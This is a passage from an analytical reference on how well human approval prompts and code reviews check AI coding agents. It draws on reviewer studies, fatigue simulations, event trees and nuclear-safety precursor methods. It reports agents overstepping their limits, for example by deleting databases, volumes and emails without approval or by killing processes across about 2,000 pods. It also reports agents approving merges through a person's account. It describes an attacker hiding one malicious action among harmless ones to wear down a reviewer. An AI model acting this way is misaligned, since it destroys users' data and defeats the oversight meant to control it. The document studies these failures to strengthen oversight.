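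The study doesn't measure code quality, so it is hard to rule out that reviewers requested fewer changes because the agents had earned their trust. Requests for changes halved, so if reviewers objected to the same share of faulty pull requests throughout, the share of pull requests that were faulty must also have roughly halved. That would be a large improvement in seven months, but companies did update their agents during 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks how often merged agent-written pull requests need a later fix, compared with human-written ones. Data of that kind, matched to individual reviewers, could show whether the trust was earned.

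Yu and colleagues have some evidence against better code as the explanation. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so the later ones were probably not much simpler, although size is a crude guide to difficulty. They also estimated how approval changed with the number of reviews done and with the date for 343 reviewers. Approval rose with the number of reviews for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%, whereas better agents should have produced an effect of the date. But the number of reviews and the date increase together for every reviewer, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects well.

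Reviewers' experience could also improve the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 26% of people's review comments on agent-written pull requests gave instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer who gets better at instructing an agent with experience will receive better code and have good reason to approve more of it.

The longer waits are consistent with a heavier workload, but they include the time before the reviewer opened the pull request, so they don't show how long anybody spent reading. Longer waits were only weakly correlated with more approval (0.08, which could be chance). If overwork had made reviewers more lenient, approval of human-written code should also have risen, but it fell. It could also have fallen because developers gave their easier tasks to agents, leaving human-written pull requests that were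 harder to approve.

The main evidence for habituation is that reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. That seems too strong, since a good reason to trust the code is also a good reason to spend less time on it. Part of the correlation also comes from how reviews are recorded. A comment-only review normally contains a comment and an approval needs none, so a reviewer who switched from commenting to approving would leave fewer comments even if they read every line.

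Habituation like that in the warning experiments would be surprising here. The students in the app-store experiment partly recovered after a day's break, and the typical reviewer's 17 reviews could be spread over weeks or months. Habituation also spreads between things that look alike, and human-written and agent-written pull requests appear on the same GitHub pages, so habituation to one would probably carry over to the other. The pattern looks more like that of plant checkers who miss errors because they trust a reliable operator, even when that trust is justified.

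The results come from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and may not hold in private companies. Most of the effect also comes from GitHub's Copilot, where approval rose by 9.1 percentage points among reviewers of its pull requests. The rises for Devin and Codex were small enough to be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues found what they describe as an opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the human-written rate of about 14%. The two trends are compatible because whether a review happens and what the reviewer decides are separate branch points on an event tree. A harmful change became more likely to reach a reviewer, but the reviewer may have become less likely to stop it.

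### Attention as a budget

Sending people more decisions to review can make a system less safe if they check less carefully as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which a guard program scores the risk of each of an agent's actions, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold gives the person more to review.

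Turan's simulated reviewer catches every harmful action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a harmful action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

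| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the person, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

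No people took part, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve is also generous, since even an exhausted simulated reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session. The simulation shows that less than full review can be optimal, but a company can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

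The model uses one running count of everything the person reviews. If that is realistic, answering 50 permission prompts in the morning would weaken the same person's review of a pull request in the afternoon. Neither Turan nor Yu and colleagues tested this.

### Was the approval a mistake?

Calculating a miss rate requires deciding which actions were harmful or risky. To see how much opinions differ, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each sorted the 125 actions by whether they were safe to run, needed a person's approval or should be blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

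The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The pragmatic persona would therefore have let through at least 42 actions that the cautious one would have blocked or referred to a person. By the cautious persona's standard, it missed at least 42 of the 80 risky actions, or about 53%, and neither fatigue nor carelessness caused those misses.

Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these personas do. Turan also weighted the set towards hard cases, so disagreement over an agent's ordinary actions is probably smaller. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, for instance, were clearly dangerous. But for actions that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, a miss rate depends partly on whose standard the researcher adopted. Turan's reference labels are one person's judgement, and the personas' majority verdict matched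 them 74% of the time.

Harm alone doesn't make an approval a mistake. The tree should record that a person approved a harmful action, but whether that person judged badly depends on what other competent people would have done with the same information. An investigator could test this by showing the original prompt or pull request, mixed in with harmless ones, to several reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most of them approve it too, replacing or retraining the original approver is unlikely to help, and it would be better to change what reviewers see or block such actions automatically.

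The record of an approval can also leave out its conditions. Manji's study of his own startup, *Who Approved This?* (2026), describes an engineer who approved two agent-written pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Anyone counting approvals would wrongly conclude that the engineer had missed the problem.

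### Two approvals by one person

A developer may approve an agent's command to change some code, and later approve the pull request that contains the change. The log then shows two human approvals, but the second came from someone who had already decided that the change was acceptable. The probability that the reviewer approves the pull request should therefore depend on what they did earlier on that path.

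This tree reuses the invented figures for prompts and refusals from the first worked example. It also assumes that a reviewer who has not already approved the command misses a harmful change half the time. For a reviewer who has approved it, the tree uses the nuclear handbook's equation for high dependence, which raises the probability of a miss from 0.5 to 0.75.

```
Agent proposes a harmful code change
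├── No prompt (0.4)
│   └── Person reviews the pull request, misses the harm (0.5) → 0.20
└── Prompt (0.6)
    ├── Person refuses (0.2) → stopped
    └── Person approves (0.8)
        └── Same person reviews the pull request, misses the harm (0.75) → 0.36
```

The harmful change reaches the main code with a probability of 0.56. Treating the two approvals as independent would give 0.44. If a colleague who had seen none of the earlier work gave the second approval, dependence between the approvals would be low and the probability would be about 0.45. If the developer's opinion never changed between the two approvals, it would be 0.68.

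On the "no prompt" path, the pull request is the developer's first real look at the change, so their review has the basic miss rate. The review may therefore be more likely to catch a problem after a session in auto mode than after one in which they approved every command, if they didn't watch the agent work. This follows from the model, and nobody has measured it.

GitHub is stricter for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change can't supply one. This resembles the rule in chemical plants that an operator whose error started an event can't be counted as a safeguard against it.

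A second approval of the same pull request usually adds even less. At Manji's company, GitHub cancelled an approval whenever somebody added to the pull request afterwards, even if only to bring it up to date with the main code. One engineer said that approving again when the changes themselves were the same took "close to zero effort". Two such approvals belong on the tree as one branch point. A separate branch point is justified if the proposed changes are different or the reviewer does a different kind of check. Both engineers at the company said that their reviews mattered when they tested the code against something outside the list of changed lines, such as real data or boundary values. If the developer in the worked tree did that, assuming high dependence would be too pessimistic.

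Approvals from two accounts may not come from two people either. Manji, the company's technical lead, let his agents work through his own GitHub account. In the two weeks after the company began enforcing approval by somebody other than the author, 71 of 263 merges had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through that account. In 57 of those merges, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. Manji had made the decision himself for some of these approvals and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which.

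Research based on public logs has the same limitation. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents and found that people performed nearly all of the merges. But they identified people by their accounts, so a merge an agent made under its user's name would count as human. Agents may also have written some of the reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, though this was presumably rarer in early 2025. When the log doesn't show who decided, an investigator can draw the tree once with a person at that branch point and once with an automated reviewer, and see whether the conclusion changes.

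## When an approval counts as an independent check after an incident

After an agent destroys something, an incident report may record only that "a human approved the action". Those words can merge three questions that have different answers:

- Did a person approve? This is a fact about one moment, and a log or a witness can settle it.
- Did the approval work as a check? It did only if the person was in a position to tell this action from a harmless one and to stop it.
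- How likely would such a check be to work next time? This is a probability. One miss doesn't make it 0, and one refusal doesn't make it 1.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a Claude Code user named Wolak who had permission prompts switched on and approved a command. The shell expanded the command into something destructive, which Claude Code's permission system had not detected. Wolak's approval could hardly have worked as a check on an effect that nothing had flagged. How well the next prompt works depends on whether it lists the files that the command will delete. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in such stories, but the distinction between approving a command and checking its effect doesn't depend on the details of this one.

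### Five tests for one approval

In chemical plants, a protection layer must be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. The tests below adapt those criteria to a single approval. They are this reference's synthesis, not an established standard, and nobody has measured how often two investigators using them would agree.

1. Did anyone put this action to a person?
2. Did the prompt show what would run and what it would do?
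3. Did the person have information that did not come from the agent?
4. Did the person have enough time, a light enough workload and the authority to refuse?
5. Does a log prove each of these answers?

INERIS, a French institute that studies industrial risks, wrote *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009) mainly for assessing plants in advance, but suggests that investigators can also use its criteria to find the causes of incidents.

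In many of the worst losses, there was no independent check because no person was asked for approval. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 cases of real-world damage, of which 65 involved deletion or the destruction of code. In almost all of those 65, a coding agent ran destructive commands without a confirmation step. Cyera sells data security, and its count can't show how often prompts prevent such losses. Standing approvals, bypass modes and automated reviewers don't count as independent checks either, because they let an action run without asking a person about it.

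An instruction to ask first isn't an independent check if the harness doesn't enforce it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believes it lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. An announcement that the agent is about to act is a borderline case, because the person can interrupt but hasn't approved anything.

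To show what would run, a prompt has to include whatever the command depends on, such as the expanded file names or the state file that Terraform will read. An approval passes this test if a competent reader could have worked out the consequence from the prompt, even if the person who approved it did not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people don't necessarily understand a request just because it is on the screen. If the person misread a prompt that contained the necessary information, the check existed and failed, but if the information was missing, the person had nothing to check.

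INERIS accepts a verification as independent if a different person does it, or if the same person does it in a separate work sequence. Noticing one's own slip while doing the task does not count. If everything a user knows about an agent's command came from the agent, the user's approval is not an independent check, because one mistaken belief can mislead both of them. This is true even though the approval seems to meet the INERIS criterion, since the user is not the agent.

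AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning along with the proposed action, the data sources and the possible consequences. The reasoning helps reviewers who know enough to spot a mistake. If an agent writes "this volume must belong to the test environment", a reviewer who knows otherwise can see the error, but one who doesn't may be convinced. AWS is more cautious about software, and warns against leaving the risk rating to a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could use that content to influence the rating. The same caution makes sense for human reviewers, since the agent's reasoning may mislead them too.

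Bringing in somebody new does not guarantee a fresh view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), warns that people find it hard to abandon their first interpretation despite new evidence. It gives the example of the Three Mile Island accident, where a relief valve stayed open for a long time even though there were new signs of the problem and different staff had arrived.

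An investigator can use INERIS's scoring to judge time and workload. A human barrier starts at level 2, meaning it fails between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. The analyst then deducts up to two points each for difficulty in getting the information, deciding what to do, and doing it. An ordinary permission prompt might lose one point because it looks like all the others, and another because the person has to interpret a command. It would lose none for the action itself, because pressing "no" is easy. The barrier would then be at level 0 and get no credit. The scoring is a matter of judgement, but it fits the experiment in which people refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

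An approver's authority to refuse is easy to overlook because the user of a coding agent usually has it. A junior employee who has to finish a migration tonight with an agent that a manager chose may feel less free to refuse.

The five answers lead to one of three grades. An approval gets no credit if the action never reached a person or the prompt did not show its consequence. It gets reduced credit if it passes both of those tests but not all of the other three. Full credit, the factor of ten that plants usually give a human check, requires a yes to all five. Similarly, the NRC's handbook generally gives no credit for a possible repair by operators who lacked the time, a clear cue, the resources, or a procedure and training.

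If there is no proof that an approval was an independent check, the investigator should not credit it as one. The lack of proof is not evidence against the person who gave the approval, since most users don't decide what their tools record.

### What the log has to contain

Five fields would answer most of these questions:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | What the person could have known |
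| Command run, with its arguments | Whether the action matched what the person approved |
| Rule applied | Whether a person, a standing approval, a mode or a reviewer decided |
| Prompt number in the session | How much repetition came before it |
| Seconds to answer | Whether the person had time to read it |

A log should record the prompt text and the command in separate fields because they can differ, as they probably did in Wolak's case. It should also record who answered and distinguish the person from an agent using the person's account. If the command reads a file, such as a script or a state file, the log should include a copy or fingerprint of that file.

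A fast response is better evidence that the approver didn't read the prompt than a slow response is that they did. Someone who answers a 40-word prompt in one second has almost certainly not read it, since reading that many words takes around ten seconds. An answer after three minutes is weak evidence that they read it, because they may have been doing something else.

Existing tools record part of this. Anthropic lists the fields that Cowork, its general-purpose agent, can export for every permission decision. They include the time, the event's position in the session, the tool's name, whether the answer was yes or no, and the source of the decision. The six possible sources distinguish a configuration setting from a person's answer, and a permanent choice from a temporary one. An investigator could therefore recognise a standing approval and work out the prompt number by counting the earlier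 human answers. However, none of the six sources is an automated reviewer, and the list doesn't include the prompt's wording or the time it appeared. AWS recommends recording the times of both the notification and the response, which would show how many seconds the person took to answer.

Niemi, who writes for the software company Elastic, reports that Claude Code's log export is off by default and that, once turned on, it omits users' messages and the arguments of each tool call unless the company changes two more settings. With those two settings unchanged, a log might show that somebody approved a shell command without showing which command. A transcript on the user's own machine may show it, provided that the command didn't delete the transcript.

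*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that a company using OpenAI's Codex can prove that every shell command that ran either matched a rule or had a human click. This shows only whether a person approved. Vaughan also suggests keeping a 10% sample of the data for routine monitoring. If sampling applies to permission decisions, the log has a one in ten chance of containing the approval an investigator needs, so companies should exempt those records. His suggestion to export them to storage that nobody can alter is good, because an agent with the user's privileges can usually change a log on the user's computer.

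Even a complete record of approvals may not show what a command did. In the OpenClaw case, *Holding Agents Accountable* concludes that a structured record of consent could have identified every unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated deletion tool. If the agent had used the shell, the record could have flagged an unapproved shell command but not the emails it deleted.

### Five approvals from the earlier cases

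| Approval | Credit | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever setting let Cursor's agent delete the PocketOS volume without asking | None | On the founder's account, nobody saw this action before it ran. |
| Grigorev letting "terraform destroy" run at DataTalks.Club | None | He knew the command, but nothing he saw listed the live database, and the agent was his only source for why the command made sense. |
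| A tester's yes to a planted command after 50 or more prompts | Reduced, and close to none | The prompt showed a clearly dangerous command and the tester was free to refuse. But only about 5% did so at that stage. |
| The engineer's conditional approval at Manji's startup | Reduced | The engineer found the misleading figure, but GitHub recorded an ordinary approval and the change went in unfixed. |
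| Grigorev reading a Terraform plan and running it himself, as he does now | Full, provisionally | Terraform and not the agent works out what will change, and he chooses when to run it. He would still need to keep the plans and test himself. |

Only evidence that somebody saw a prompt and accepted it would change the PocketOS grade, so the grade doesn't depend on finding out which of Cursor's settings was active.

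Grigorev's full credit is provisional because nobody has measured how often he would miss an unwanted deletion in a long plan. He could find out by having a colleague slip one into some of the plans he reviews. Catching about 29 in a row would support, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 0.1.

At Manji's company, the review found the fault but did not stop it. The engineer might have stopped it by requesting changes instead of approving with a condition.

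"Reduced" credit covers a wide range. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts had a miss rate of 95%, which gives a credit factor of about 1.05 (1 / 0.95). In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the best interface approved 24% of malicious requests, which gives a factor of about four. Where somebody has measured a miss rate under similar conditions, an investigator should use that number instead of the word "reduced."

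The grades describe the circumstances of an approval, not the ability of the person who gave it. The testers' approvals get slightly more credit than Grigorev's in February only because a tester who read the prompt could have seen the danger.

### How the nuclear regulator counts past successes

The tests deal with approvals that came before harm. A refusal leaves no damage, so companies have little reason to investigate it, although it can reveal as much about the danger as an approval.

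Nuclear regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s. In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study recommended that the NRC analyse possible accident precursors as they appeared. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following year, an inquiry also called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* quotes the NRC's definition of a precursor, which is an event or condition observed at a plant that could lead to core damage if further failures also occurred.

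The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme selects events. Contractors screen roughly 100 to 200 plant reports each year and discard about 85% of them, and analysts examine the rest. In general, an event is a precursor if it brought the chance of core damage to at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it brought that chance to at least one in 1,000.

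The calculation uses a rule that the NRC's handbook calls the "Failure Memory Approach":

- The event that began the sequence gets a probability of 1, because it happened.
- Whatever failed during the event counts as failed.
- Whatever worked, or had no part in the event, keeps its ordinary chance of failing.

Under the rule, the analyst gives no extra credit for a good outcome. In the handbook's example, a worker who goes to check a steam-driven pump after a reactor shutdown could stop the pump before an oil leak destroys it. The analyst still has to consider the chance that the worker would have arrived too late.

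According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's analysts originally estimated each safeguard's ordinary chance of failure by comparing the failures observed between 1969 and 1979 with estimates of how often the safeguard had been needed, including during tests. The equivalent for a prompt is the share of planted commands that the approver misses, since planting commands serves the same purpose as testing a plant's safeguards.

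### A refusal at prompt 60

Suppose an agent proposes a destructive command that nobody asked for, in the 60th approval prompt of the session. The user reads the prompt and refuses. Nothing is lost, and the user may forget about it by evening.

To treat this as a precursor, an analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the agent's proposal and to the prompt, which the settings required for this command. Although the person refused the command, the analyst still uses the ordinary miss rate for that stage of a session, about 0.95 in Anthropic's experiment. If the command had run, the chance of unrecoverable damage would have been about 0.40, the share that Zhong and colleagues found among reports in which they could judge recovery.

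The chance of permanent loss was therefore 1 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 0.38. The remaining 0.62 is a 0.05 chance that the user refuses plus a 0.57 chance that the user approves and somebody repairs the damage.

This figure is illustrative, because its two parts come from different populations. The 0.95 comes from paid testers who saw a planted command in a test environment, and the 0.40 comes from real users whose losses were bad enough to report in public. The 0.40 also includes partial losses. The share for total loss alone was 23%, which gives 0.22.

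The target of the command can matter more than either average. The chance of permanent loss was about 0.01 if the command would have deleted files that a backup restores 99 times out of 100, but about 0.95 if it would have deleted a database with no separate backup. An investigator can usually find out which case applies, and should replace the 0.40 accordingly. The investigator should be as skeptical of an untested backup as of the user's refusal.

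Treating the prompt as certain to appear makes little difference to the result. If the prompt had appeared partly by luck, say because slightly different wording would have matched a standing approval, its appearance would count under the rule as a success that might not have happened. With the 0.6 chance of a prompt from the earlier worked tree, the result is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 0.39.

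The user's refusal may be evidence of how carefully that user reads prompts. If one person in 20 reads every prompt and the other 19 read none, somebody who refuses at prompt 60 would almost certainly refuse again. If everybody catches one harmful command in 20, the refusal was luck. A single refusal is consistent with both. The precursor method ignores this question because it measures how dangerous the situation was, not how good the user is. A company that wanted to predict the same user's next answer would have to take the refusal into account, and would need more of that user's answers.

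The method can also be used to compare near misses. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. With the classifier's 11% miss rate and the same 0.40 chance that a missed command causes permanent loss, the overall chance of permanent loss was about 0.04, roughly a ninth of the chance with the tired user. The 0.40 is probably too high here, because a company can often restart a training job from a saved copy.

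### When the check was missing and nothing went wrong

Some of the most useful precursors involve no refusal. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for individual commands and whose machines held credentials with access to production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.

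The NRC would call this a degraded condition, meaning that a safeguard was unavailable but no initiating event had occurred. For such cases, it calculates how much the safeguard's absence raised the risk over that period.

This example repeats the calculation with invented exposure figures. Three developers each run 20 sessions a day for 30 days, for a total of 1,800 sessions. An agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 sessions, so the team can expect 1.8 harmful proposals. Without any check, 40% of them end in permanent loss, which is 0.72 expected losses. A person who refuses 17% of harmful proposals lowers expected losses from 0.72 to 0.60, and a classifier alone that misses 11% lowers them from 0.72 to 0.08. Turning off the prompts therefore added 0.12 expected losses, while not having the classifier added 0.64, about five times as much.

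Public collections of incidents will mostly lack such cases. Harmful actions that no attacker caused may be getting more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents. Those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The growth could also reflect wider use of agents or better reporting.

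### Hindsight

After a database is lost, the warning signs in the prompt look obvious and any approval looks careless. The tests reduce this problem because they are based on what was on the screen at the time. But an investigator must still judge whether the prompt "showed the consequence", and will find the consequence there more easily if they already know what it was.

As with a disputed pull request, someone who doesn't know the outcome can judge the case. This person uses the log to apply the first four tests to the harmful approval and a few harmless ones. If the results and response times match, the approver was no more careless with the harmful prompt than with the others. The investigator should then ask why the conditions made quick approval normal.

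Hindsight also flatters. After a refusal, people tend to conclude that the system worked, and the 0.38 is a correction to that.

### Blame

An approval leaves a record with a name and a time, which makes the approver easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

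Each failed test points the investigator to a different part of the system. If the action never reached a person, the investigator should look at the harness's defaults and at whoever changed them. If the prompt hid the consequence, the prompt was badly designed. If the agent was the only source of information, the tools lack an independent record. If the approver had too many prompts or too little time, the product's designers or the employer should address that.

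The NRC has one programme that evaluates how much a plant operator's own shortcomings mattered, and a separate precursor programme that counts everything abnormal about an event, whether or not anybody was at fault. In the precursor programme, a pump that was out of service for routine maintenance raises the calculated risk just as a neglected one does. An agent's developers could similarly record that a person missed a harmful command, and use the miss to estimate the risk, without first deciding whether the person should have caught it.

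This argument has limits, because users do make choices. If the prompt named the live database, the user had information beyond the prompt and no time pressure, and they approved in one second according to the log, then "careless" may be an accurate description.

### Whether no credit means no prompt

A company can keep asking people for approval even if their approvals earn little credit. In plants, a safeguard that earns no credit can stay in place, but the analyst can't use it to justify leaving out another one. The first low-level alarm on the storage spheres earned no credit, yet regulations still required the plant to inspect it every year.

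A prompt also tells the user what the agent is doing, and a user who is following the work can interrupt it. A miss rate doesn't measure this benefit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than other users, and also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that some people supervise better by watching than by answering prompts, though experienced users may instead interrupt more because they take on longer or riskier tasks.

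The objection is reasonable when applied to people. INERIS warns that workers whose safety rounds have never found a fault may start to feel that the rounds are pointless. Telling users that their approvals don't count would presumably encourage the same feeling. INERIS suggests surprise visits and spot checks to keep people's attention on the task, and planted commands would do the same for approval prompts.

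AWS wants agents to pause for a person only where human judgement changes the outcome, which would exclude most test runs and file reads but keep deletions in production. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes 27 of its 199 incidents to high-impact actions that in a human process would have needed a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Of these, only the confirmation depends on somebody paying attention at the time. A company that sets limits and narrows scope first can save confirmation for the few actions that still get through, when the person has the time and information to refuse.
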